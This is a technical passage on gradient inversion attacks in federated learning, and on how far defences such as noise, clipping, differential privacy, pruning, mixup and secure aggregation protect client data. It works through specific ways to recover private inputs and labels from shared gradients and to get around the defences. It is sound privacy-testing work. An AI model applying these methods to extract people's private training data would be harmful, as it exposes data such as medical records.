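Under FedAvg, the observer sees only the total change in the weights. As *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) describes, the client also shuffles its records into new batches every epoch, so the observer doesn't know which records shared a batch.

Fan and colleagues treated the total change as an approximate gradient. They used batches of 16 tissue images and pretrained weights:

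| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | 18.40 | 16.74 | 15.57 | 14.34 | 13.55 |

Twelve steps cover 192 images, so much of the loss in quality comes from having more images to separate. The rest comes from the weights changing between steps. The 20.4% of pairs that the volunteers accepted came from this 12-step setting, so some images were still recognisable even though the average was 13.55 dB.

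An observer can do better by simulating the client's steps on the dummy data, but needs the client's settings. Guo and colleagues compared three levels of knowledge on CIFAR-100. With five local epochs and batches of 16, the PSNR was 14.85 dB if the observer knew the local batch size, learning rate and number of epochs, 12.22 dB with wrong guesses, and 11.03 dB if the observer ignored the local steps altogether. The last figure is no better than the plain picture. (Two rows of their wrong-guess results agree in every digit of all three scores, which suggests a copying error.)

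Whether the batch size is known depends on the observer. A central server usually sets it, and in FedAvg also knows how many records each client has. Someone who only intercepts the updates may know neither. If an update comes from a single step, they can often get around this by estimating the batch size from the rank of the weight gradient or by including spare dummy inputs.

Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg itself resists optimisation-based attacks. *SOMP* found almost no such resistance for text. It attacked the language model GPT-2 on film reviews, using local batches of four. It scored the results by ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words. The score was 99.1 after two local epochs and 95.7 after twenty. With ten epochs, it rose from 95.3 to 99.8 when the learning rate fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. The weights barely move at such small learning rates, so their total change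 is close to a multiple of one gradient. Text also has a finite vocabulary, so an approximate match can still identify the right word.

For a fully connected first layer, the local steps do less damage than the image scores suggest, because the layer's input doesn't change when the weights do. Suppose a client takes T steps on one record x, with error signals δ₁ to δ_T. The total changes are

weight change = −η(δ₁ + … + δ_T)xᵀ,  bias change = −η(δ₁ + … + δ_T)

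Dividing a row of the weight change by the matching entry of the bias change still gives x exactly. In the three-class example with a learning rate of 0.1, two steps change the first row of weights by about (0.098, 0.196) and the first bias by 0.098, which gives x = (1, 2). Treating the change as two identical gradients estimates the label as (0.734, 0.171, 0.095) instead of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so the observer has to simulate the two steps to find the exact label.

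With several records, the total weight change looks like the gradient of one large batch, where each record's error signal is the sum of its error signals over the steps. This holds for plain gradient descent and for momentum. It fails if the client uses Adam, which rescales every weight separately, and in deeper layers, whose inputs change as the weights of earlier layers change.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

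In a layer with frozen weights W₀, LoRA's two small trainable matrices are A, with r rows, and B, with r columns, where r is the rank:

z = W₀x + BAx + b

The client shares only the gradients of the trained parts. For one example these are

gradient of B = δ(Ax)ᵀ,  gradient of A = (Bᵀδ)xᵀ

B normally starts at zero, which makes the gradient of A zero in the first step. The gradient of B then depends on x only through the r numbers in Ax and the error signal δ. With a rank of 16 and an input of 1,000 values, this leaves most of the input undetermined. Once B is no longer zero, every non-zero row of A's gradient is a multiple of the whole input. If the client also trains and shares the bias, the observer knows δ and can compute Bᵀδ. Dividing a non-zero row by its matching entry in Bᵀδ then recovers x, a leak that a test of only the first step would miss.

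Larger batches are harder to recover because A's gradient has at most r independent rows, however many examples contribute to it. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* mentions a similar limit for an attack on language models, which works only if the number of tokens is no greater than the rank.

In vision transformers, the LoRA matrices are usually deep inside the network. Guo and colleagues recovered small images from LoRA gradients but failed with large ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* found that different images could have nearly identical gradients, and that restarts often returned the right pieces of an image in the wrong places. Adding trainable position information to every layer of the model raised the standard generator-based attack's score from 15.77 to 25.91 dB on single CIFAR-10 images, and from 12.10 to 20.97 dB on batches of four.

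That improvement requires the server to prescribe the altered architecture before training starts. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* still calls the server honest-but-curious, because clients know about the change and it improves accuracy. That description is doubtful under Valadi and colleagues' definition, which forbids changes to the model. The relevant figure for a model with ordinary frozen position information is 15.77 dB.

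### When convolutions come first

When the fully connected layer follows convolutional layers, turning its recovered features into a picture takes a second inversion:

1. Recover the features h, by division for one example or with a batch attack for several.
2. Start from a dummy image x′ and run it through the convolutional layers to get its features f(x′).
3. Adjust x′ to bring f(x′) closer to h, usually with a smoothness penalty.
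4. If the convolutional gradients are available, add their matching loss to the objective.

Matching features alone takes less computation than matching gradients, because it needs only first derivatives. But recovering the image this way is difficult because the convolutional layers discard so much information. VGG-16 reduces a photograph of 150,528 values to 25,088 features before its first fully connected layer. ResNet-18 averages over all positions and keeps only 512 features, so many images share the same ones.

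The tester should score both the recovered features and the picture reconstructed from them. If the features are accurate but the picture is bad, the second inversion has failed, and the fully connected layer still leaks its inputs.

### Is the threat overstated?

Recent studies of realistic set-ups disagree, mainly about images. Valadi and colleagues think the threat is overstated. Even when the observer knew the label and the batch held only one image, most modern image classifiers and all three object detectors they tested resisted reconstruction under normal training. Among the standard ImageNet models, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch stopped this.

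ResNet-18 leaked when batch normalisation and ReLU came before each convolution, but not when they came after it. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each value using statistics of the client's own data, which makes the gradient depend on the input in a more complicated way. When the client used fixed statistics instead, the second version leaked too, so a test has to use the same mode as the real client.

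The client may also share its running statistics, which the server can use to work out the private batch's statistics. The new running mean is usually 90% the old running mean and 10% the batch's mean, so the batch's mean is ten times the new running mean minus nine times the old one. Using the batch's statistics raised the SSIM on the vulnerable ResNet-18 from 0.030 to 0.054. Both scores are very low for images that Valadi and colleagues judged recognisable.

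Fan and colleagues think that the threat is understated and that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. Their attack matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries and damps steps that would overshoot. With pretrained weights and one local step, it reached 20.07 dB on ImageNet and 23.06 dB on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10.26 dB on CIFAR-10 for the attack from *Inverting Gradients*. A plain picture would get about 12 dB, so the older attack failed outright in this test.

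The disagreement is over whether an attack fails because the gradient lacks the information or because the search can't find it. Fan and colleagues argue that a unique solution is likely because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. For fully connected networks, they cite the uniqueness result from *Inverting Gradients*, but don't mention that it requires a bias. The number of weights is also weak evidence, since many of the equations given by their gradients may be nearly redundant.

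Valadi and colleagues try to separate the two explanations with a probe that moves in a straight line from random noise to the private image. At points along the line, it checks whether a step towards the image lowers the matching loss more than the best of ten random steps of the same length. For the three detectors in training mode, the best random step did better at 88% to 97% of the points. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, adapted to small images, it did better at only 9% and 1%, yet the full attack still failed.

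Valadi and colleagues read both patterns as a lack of information in the gradient. The evidence doesn't go that far. A rough loss surface can hide a unique solution, and a loss that points towards the image is what one would expect if a better search could succeed. (The probe costs much less than a full attack, but it doesn't work at 224 × 224 pixels, where it gave resistant and vulnerable models the same score.)

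The two groups also tested different models, and Fan and colleagues' scores were lower on a vision transformer, at 15.64 dB for batches of 32 tissue images. The effect of model size is also unsettled. Guo and colleagues found it harder to recover a single image from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from ResNet-18, while Fan and colleagues got better results on deeper and wider networks.

We can infer little from either side's image results about a network that begins with a fully connected layer. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. They also exclude the small convolutional networks common in medical imaging, because these resemble the models that leaked data.

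### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stuck well above zero | Poor search, wrong label, unknown dropout masks or unmodelled local steps | Evaluate the loss at the private input. If it is near zero, the search is at fault; if not, the tester's model of the client is wrong |
| Loss tiny from the start, input still noise | Confident model with a very small gradient | Divide by the squared length of the true gradient |
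| Loss zero, values all wrong by one factor | Unbiased layer and a soft dummy label | Compare directions, then fix the scale from a known input value or the label's pattern |
| Same input recovered several times | Batch size set too low, or several dummy inputs in one minimum | Count distinct inputs and repeat with spare dummy inputs |
| Two or more images blended | A neuron that responds to several examples, or mixup in training | Repeat with a batch of one and mixup switched off |
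| Right pieces in the wrong places | Too little position information, as with LoRA | Compare several restarts |
| Plausible image with the wrong details | A generator that fills in what the gradient lacks | Replace the true gradient with noise |
| Accurate features, poor image | Convolutions that discard detail | Score the features and the image separately |
| Uniform grey image | Rounding in single precision | Repeat in double precision |

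## Defences and what they cost

For a single training example, a fully connected layer's weight gradient is δxᵀ. A defence protects the input x only if it changes this product in a way that an observer can't undo. Many published defences stop gradient matching, but a short calculation on the same gradient can still recover the input.

### Noise

Suppose the client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the weight gradient. The observer then receives

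G = δxᵀ + N

where N is the noise. For now, assume that the bias gradient g = δ is exact. Dividing row r by its bias entry gives each input value an error of about σ/|g_r|. In the three-class example with σ = 0.01, this is 0.018 for row 1 and 1.0 for row 3.

The observer can do better by combining all the rows:

Gᵀg / ‖g‖² = x(δ · δ)/‖δ‖² + Nᵀδ/‖δ‖² = x + Nᵀδ/‖δ‖²

Each entry of the last term is a sum of independent noise values, weighted by the entries of δ. Its standard deviation is σ‖δ‖/‖δ‖², or σ/‖g‖. In the example ‖g‖ is about 0.79, so the typical error is 0.013 per input value, and the observer still recovers (1, 2) to within about 1%. For a single training example, this formula is the same as averaging the bias ratios with the weights that Bouros and Liavas use, the squares of the bias gradients. Adding noise of the same size to the bias gradient mostly changes the scale of the result,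 and raises the typical errors to 0.018 for the first input and 0.028 for the second.

The error σ/‖g‖ depends on the size of the error signal, so the same noise protects some gradients much better than others. It protects more when the model is confident and δ is small, and in a batch, where each example contributes only δ_i/B. With 32 examples, an input that the observer can isolate has an error 32 times larger, or about 0.40 in this example. The noise protects less if the client uses the same record repeatedly, because pooling 100 gradients of similar size, each with fresh noise, cuts the error tenfold.

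Fixed noise also does the most harm to training when gradients are small. Ren and Zhang found that it turned the gradient further from its true direction as training went on, making the later stages unstable. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.001 cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.21% to 87.09%, and σ = 0.004 cut it to 85.06%. The weaker noise hardly affected CI-Net, an attack that reconstructs images with a generative network. The SSIM of its reconstructions was 0.99 without noise, 0.94 with σ = 0.001 and 0.29 with σ = 0.004.

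### Clipping and differential privacy

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. By itself it hides almost nothing about the input, because it scales the weight and bias gradients by the same factor, which cancels in the bias ratio. In the three-class example, the bias ratio still gives x = (1, 2) after the gradient is clipped from length 1.94 to 1. Only the recovered label changes, from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.531, 0.374, 0.095).

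Ren and Zhang propose a safety condition that guarantees more protection the further the shared gradient is from the true one. Clipping is a problem for this condition because it moves the example's gradient by 0.94 but protects only the label. The condition covers only an attacker who tries to match the altered gradient exactly, and clipping can be defeated by one who accounts for the alteration.

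Clipping becomes useful together with noise, because it limits how much any one example can change the update. DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, clips each example's gradient, adds the results together and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC. The number z is the noise multiplier. Differential privacy requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

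P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε P(output in S, given D′) + τ

Here τ is a small allowance for failure, which most papers write as δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. One record can change the probability of any result by about 10% at ε = 0.1, and by a factor of about 55 at ε = 4.

This guarantee holds against every attack, including future attacks and those by people who already know a lot about the record. It also adds up over training rounds in a known way, so a client can limit its total exposure. When an attack fails, a tester learns only that this attack failed on these gradients, so testing can provide neither assurance.

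Noise can defeat reconstruction at levels far too low to give a useful differential privacy guarantee. On a small fully connected network, the attacks of Bouros and Liavas stopped producing recognisable images soon after the noise multiplier z passed 0.0046. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, that multiplier gives an ε above 20,000 for a single update. The ε is so high because differential privacy has to hold against an observer who knows all the other records and has a candidate for the last one. This observer can subtract the known gradients and take the dot product of what remains with the candidate's gradient. If the candidate's clipped gradient has length C, its presence shifts the result by 1/z, or 217, standard deviations. Noise that makes a patient's scan unrecognisable in a reconstruction may therefore still let someone who has the scan confirm that the client trained on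 it.

Noise doesn't protect clients from the server if the server adds it after collecting the updates, because the server already has the exact gradients. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three differentially private methods with the protection applied before the server combined the updates. With ε = 4 and 20 clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 29% to 52%, compared with 70% for ordinary federated averaging. Protecting clients from the server with a meaningful guarantee can therefore greatly reduce accuracy.

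### Why published noise thresholds disagree

Zhu and colleagues tested several defences against DLG in 2019. The table gives the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and whether the attack still worked.

| Change to the gradient | Accuracy | DLG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Succeeds |
| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻⁴ | 75.6% | Succeeds |
| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻³ | 73.3% | Succeeds, with visible errors |
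| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻² | 45.3% | Fails |
| Half precision | 76.1% | Succeeds |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Fails |

Laplace noise gave nearly the same results, with an accuracy of 46.2% at a variance of 10⁻². Zhu and colleagues concluded that noise stops the attack only when it starts to damage accuracy.

These results measure the limits of DLG's search, so they are now mostly of historical interest. At a variance of 10⁻² (σ = 0.1), weight noise in the three-class layer would cause an error of 0.13 per input value, by the combined formula, and the observer would still have a fair estimate of (1, 2).

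Wang and colleagues used the same range of noise variances but still recovered every smoothed label at a variance of 10⁻². This doesn't contradict the DLG result, for which Zhu and colleagues needed to recover a recognisable image. Wang and colleagues added noise only to the last layer's gradient and looked only for the label, which their method gets from a single unknown number.

Bouros and Liavas instead measured noise relative to the gradient, using the signal-to-noise ratio

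SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖clipped gradient‖² / expected ‖noise‖²)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the noise vector is as long as the gradient. With batches of 32, the attacks could still recover some meaningful images down to about 0 dB from a three-layer fully connected network, and down to about −15 dB from VGG-16. Attacks that only penalised inputs for leaving the gradient's subspace were generally the least affected by the noise. The Cocktail Party Attack was the most affected on the fully connected network.

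It may seem surprising that anything survives when the noise is longer than the gradient. But the noise is spread over every weight, while δxᵀ repeats the same input in every row. For one example, a layer with K neurons and an exact bias gradient, the combined formula gives a relative error of about

1/√(K × SNR)

with the SNR as a plain ratio, not in decibels. With 512 neurons at 0 dB, the error is about 4%. With 4,096 neurons, the width of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, it is about 9% at −15 dB. Batches are harder to recover, but the formula suggests why a wider network may need a lower SNR.

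The noise multiplier at the fully connected network's threshold, 0.0046, corresponds to a variance of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 470 times smaller than the variance that stopped DLG. Bouros and Liavas could use so little noise because they had clipped each example's gradient to a length of at most 1, spread over about 1.8 million weights and biases. They added noise only when collecting gradients and never trained a model with it, so they did not measure how noise at their thresholds affects accuracy.

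Even decibel figures aren't always comparable. Ren and Zhang compute theirs from a ratio of lengths rather than of squared lengths, so their −10 dB is −20 dB on the scale that Bouros and Liavas use. A tester should report the noise, the clipping limit, the gradient's length and the batch size together.

### Rounding and pruning

Half precision fails as a defence because it keeps the relative size of each number. Of two common formats, float16 has a rounding error of at most 0.05% for numbers in its normal range, and bfloat16 at most 0.4%. The bias ratio is therefore off by at most about 0.1% in float16 and 0.8% in bfloat16.

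Eight-bit integers are coarser, but they don't reliably stop the observer from recovering the input by division either. If the client in the three-class example rounds every gradient entry to one of 255 evenly spaced levels, the first row's weight gradient becomes (−62, −125) and its bias gradient becomes −62, in units of one level. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (1, 2.02), so the observer still gets the input, even though the client has lost accuracy.

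Pruning sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. Zhu and colleagues found that removing 1% to 10% of entries had almost no effect on DLG, removing 20% caused visible errors, and removing more made the images unrecognisable. They considered pruning the best defence that didn't change the training set-up, because earlier work had pruned over 99% of entries without losing accuracy. That work used error compensation, in which clients keep the pruned entries and add them to later updates.

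In a fully connected layer, pruning keeps the entries most useful to an observer. The entry δ_r x_c is kept if both factors are large, so the row with the strongest error signal is pruned last. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, the bias entry δ_r is at least as large as any weight entry in its row, so a single threshold that keeps any of them also keeps the bias entry. Each remaining entry still gives its input value exactly, and a missing entry in the strongest row shows that the input value is small. In the three-class example, pruning a third of the entries removes only row 3, the least reliable row. With a ReLU layer and one example, about half the rows may already be zero, so pruning half the entries would remove nothing.

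Pruning also fails against some attacks on convolutional networks. When Ren and Zhang pruned 90% of the gradient entries on CIFAR-10, the SSIM of reconstructions from the *Inverting Gradients* attack fell from 0.47 to 0.04, but CI-Net's reconstructions still scored 0.85.

### Removing biases and changing labels

Removing the bias from the first layer stops an attacker from dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient g, but when the gradient comes from one example, this hides only the input's scale. The attacker can often recover the scale from a later layer with a bias, a known pixel value or a group of category columns. Removing biases therefore protects the data only if its scale is the sensitive part, which is rarely true.

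The sign rule that early attacks used to infer hard labels fails under label smoothing and mixup. Wang and colleagues note that both techniques may therefore act as a simple defence, though they weren't designed as one. But the weight gradient still has the form δxᵀ, so the observer can still recover the input and the soft label by division or, if the layer has no bias, usually by Wang and colleagues' scalar search.

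Mixup does offer some protection, because the observer recovers a blend. But the recovered label also reveals the proportions of the blend. Suppose a client has one photograph in each of two classes, a and b, and the observer recovers two blends:

x̃₁ = 0.7a + 0.3b,  x̃₂ = 0.2a + 0.8b

The observer can solve these two equations to recover both photographs exactly. Recovery is much harder when each class has many photographs, because the observer doesn't know which ones the client blended. Mixup also helps the observer in one way, because blended labels are hard to predict exactly. This probably keeps the error signal large late in training, so any added noise protects less.

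### Withholding or encrypting the last layer

Some systems encrypt only the gradients of the output layer, because most label attacks need them and encrypting the whole model takes much more computation. If the network starts with a fully connected layer that has a bias, this doesn't protect the inputs, because an attack that uses the ratio of that layer's weight gradients to its bias gradients doesn't need gradients from any later layer.

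The labels may leak too. Zhang and Chow, in *GDBR*, recover them from the gradient of an earlier layer. Their "gradient bridge" starts from a simple identity. For one example and a layer without a bias, multiplying row r of the weight gradient by row r of the weights, entry by entry, and adding the results gives

Σ δ_r x_c W_rc = δ_r z_r

The attack then works as follows:

1. Estimate the layer's typical activations by running 1,000 public images, or even random noise, through the model.
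2. Divide δ_r z_r by the estimated activation of each neuron to get the derivative of the loss with respect to it.
3. Carry these derivatives forward through the encrypted layers. The server knows their initial weights, so it can solve Wᵀδ = (derivative with respect to the layer's input) for δ, provided that the layer has no more outputs than inputs.
4. Estimate the average prediction p in the same way as the activations. For a batch, p minus the average δ gives the share of each class.

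With batches of 64 and public images, the recovered labels scored between 81% and 95% on five combinations of network and dataset. The score is the number of matching labels divided by the size of the union of the true and recovered lists, so these scores correspond to roughly 57 to 62 correct labels out of 64. Using random noise instead of public images gave scores of 80% to 92%. The attack weakened sharply only when the client pruned at least 90% of the gradient or added the highest level of noise tested.

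Zhang and Chow let the server draw the encrypted layers' initial weights from a range of positive numbers and, in ResNets, replace the last pooling layer with a convolution. Such a server is not honest-but-curious by the definition of Valadi and colleagues. On a fully connected network, though, the attack was only slightly less accurate with ordinary initial weights. It works mainly in the first round, before the server loses access to the encrypted weights, and it recovers label counts instead of inputs. The attack is strong evidence against encrypting only the last layer to hide labels, but clients who want to protect their inputs have a simpler reason not to rely on this defence.

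### Larger batches and secure aggregation

Zhu and colleagues also suggested larger batches and higher resolution as defences, but *SPEAR* has since exceeded DLG's limits on both for ReLU layers. Larger batches still help, especially when combined with noise, but they protect unusual records least, and a client with only a few records can't use them.

Secure aggregation effectively combines the clients' batches into one larger batch. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The vectors cancel when the server adds up all the updates, so the server learns nothing about any client's gradient beyond the total. Unlike noise, this leaves the trained model unchanged, apart from rounding. Zhu and colleagues objected that the protocol needs integers, which most neural networks don't use, but clients can round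 their gradients to a fine grid first.

For a fully connected layer, the total of the clients' updates is still a sum of outer products, one for each example from every client. If 100 clients each use 32 examples, the server has to separate 3,200 inputs, far more than batch attacks on ordinary layers can handle. But if a neuron responds to only one example, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient still gives that input exactly, although the server can't tell which client it came from. The protection also disappears if the server controls every client except the target, because it can subtract their updates from the total.

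The gradient bridge has the same limit, and Zhang and Chow explicitly assume no secure aggregation. With secure aggregation, their attack could recover at most the total label counts across clients.

Full homomorphic encryption lets the server combine updates without decrypting them, so it sees no gradients. Phong and colleagues considered the overhead tolerable in 2017, but Guo, Huang and colleagues call it prohibitive for large networks. Clients who receive the combined update, or anyone who can decrypt it, can still attack it. Differential privacy also limits this leak, so it complements encryption.

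### Defences proposed in 2026

Three recent defences are claimed to protect gradients with little loss of accuracy. They were tested mainly against existing attacks, which were not designed to take the defence into account.

In **NODE**, Ren and Zhang add noise only at right angles to the true gradient, scaled so that the cosine similarity between the true and shared gradients always equals a chosen number α. The noise shrinks as the gradient does, which avoids much of the damage to late training. They tested five attacks on a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the SSIM for two of the attacks.

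| Defence | Accuracy | *Inverting Gradients* | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.470 | 0.987 |
| Pruning, 90% | 89.66% | 0.037 | 0.851 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.004 | 85.06% | 0.046 | 0.293 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.30% | 0.031 | 0.242 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.31% | 0.030 | 0.079 |

These are good results, but an attacker who knows about NODE could adapt. The true gradient is exactly α times as long as the shared gradient, and their cosine similarity is also exactly α, so a search should aim for a cosine similarity of α instead of 1.

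The same two facts undermine Ren and Zhang's claim that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD. An observer can compute a candidate record's gradient and check both equations. A wrong candidate will almost never satisfy them, however much noise the client adds. Ren and Zhang's proof overlooks that the noise depends on the private gradient.

NODE is also weaker for a fully connected layer than the table suggests. For one example and a single layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 neurons, the noise at α = 0.1 has about ten times the norm of the gradient, but it is spread over 1.6 million entries. The strongest outer product within the noise is about 0.6 times as large as δxᵀ, so the observer can use a singular value decomposition to find the outer product that best fits the shared gradient. By standard results on random matrices, the recovered input would have a cosine similarity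 of about 0.91 to the private one. The result would differ in a deep network, where the layer may hold only a small part of the total gradient.

In **HyperFL++**, by Guo, Huang and colleagues, each client trains a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The client shares only the hypernetwork's parameters and keeps its classifier and the hypernetwork's input vector private. To test privacy, the team ran the attack from *Inverting Gradients* on 50 images, one at a time. The defence cut the PSNR of the reconstructed images from 32.64 to 8.93 dB on handwritten characters and from 16.16 to 8.31 dB on CIFAR-10.

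They argue that an adapted attack is infeasible because the server lacks the private classifier. That argument is too strong for fully connected layers. The last layer of the hypernetwork computes the generated weights θ from hidden values u and a matrix φ, as θ = φᵀu, so the gradient of φ is

u(∂L/∂θ)ᵀ

This is another outer product, so without further compression, every non-zero row is the gradient of the generated weights scaled by a single factor. If those weights include a fully connected first layer and its bias, the factor cancels when the observer divides the layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. The observer then gets x from a one-step update without knowing the classifier or the private vector. However, HyperFL++ compresses φ into two smaller matrices, which removes some of this information. Measuring how much remains would require an adapted attack.

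Guo, Huang and colleagues also report higher accuracy than ordinary federated averaging in most tests. Some of that gain probably comes from letting each client keep its own classifier, since the clients held different mixes of classes. In HyperFL, the earlier, uncompressed version, each client sent about 6.9 million numbers per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 106,400 for federated averaging.

*TIP* (Wang and Su, 2026) adds noise only to the 10% of convolutional channels that matter most to the prediction, and aims it at the high-frequency part of their filters. Wang and Su tested it against the attack from *Inverting Gradients* and against GIFD, which searches inside an image generator, with one image per batch. On CIFAR-10, TIP cut GIFD's PSNR from 20.4 to 11.15 dB, while noise on all parameters cut it to 10.33 dB. In all six comparisons, the attacks' PSNR was slightly higher under TIP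 than under ordinary noise, so TIP protected slightly less by that measure, but the model reached higher accuracy in the same number of rounds.

Wang and Su set the noise level with a formula from differential privacy, but the formula's guarantee doesn't cover the whole update because the client sends most of its parameters without noise. TIP adds no noise to the update for the fully connected layer at the end of their ResNet-18. If the gradient comes from a single example and the layer has a bias, dividing the layer's weight gradients by the matching bias gradients still gives the exact features that enter it. TIP would add no noise in a network made only of fully connected layers.
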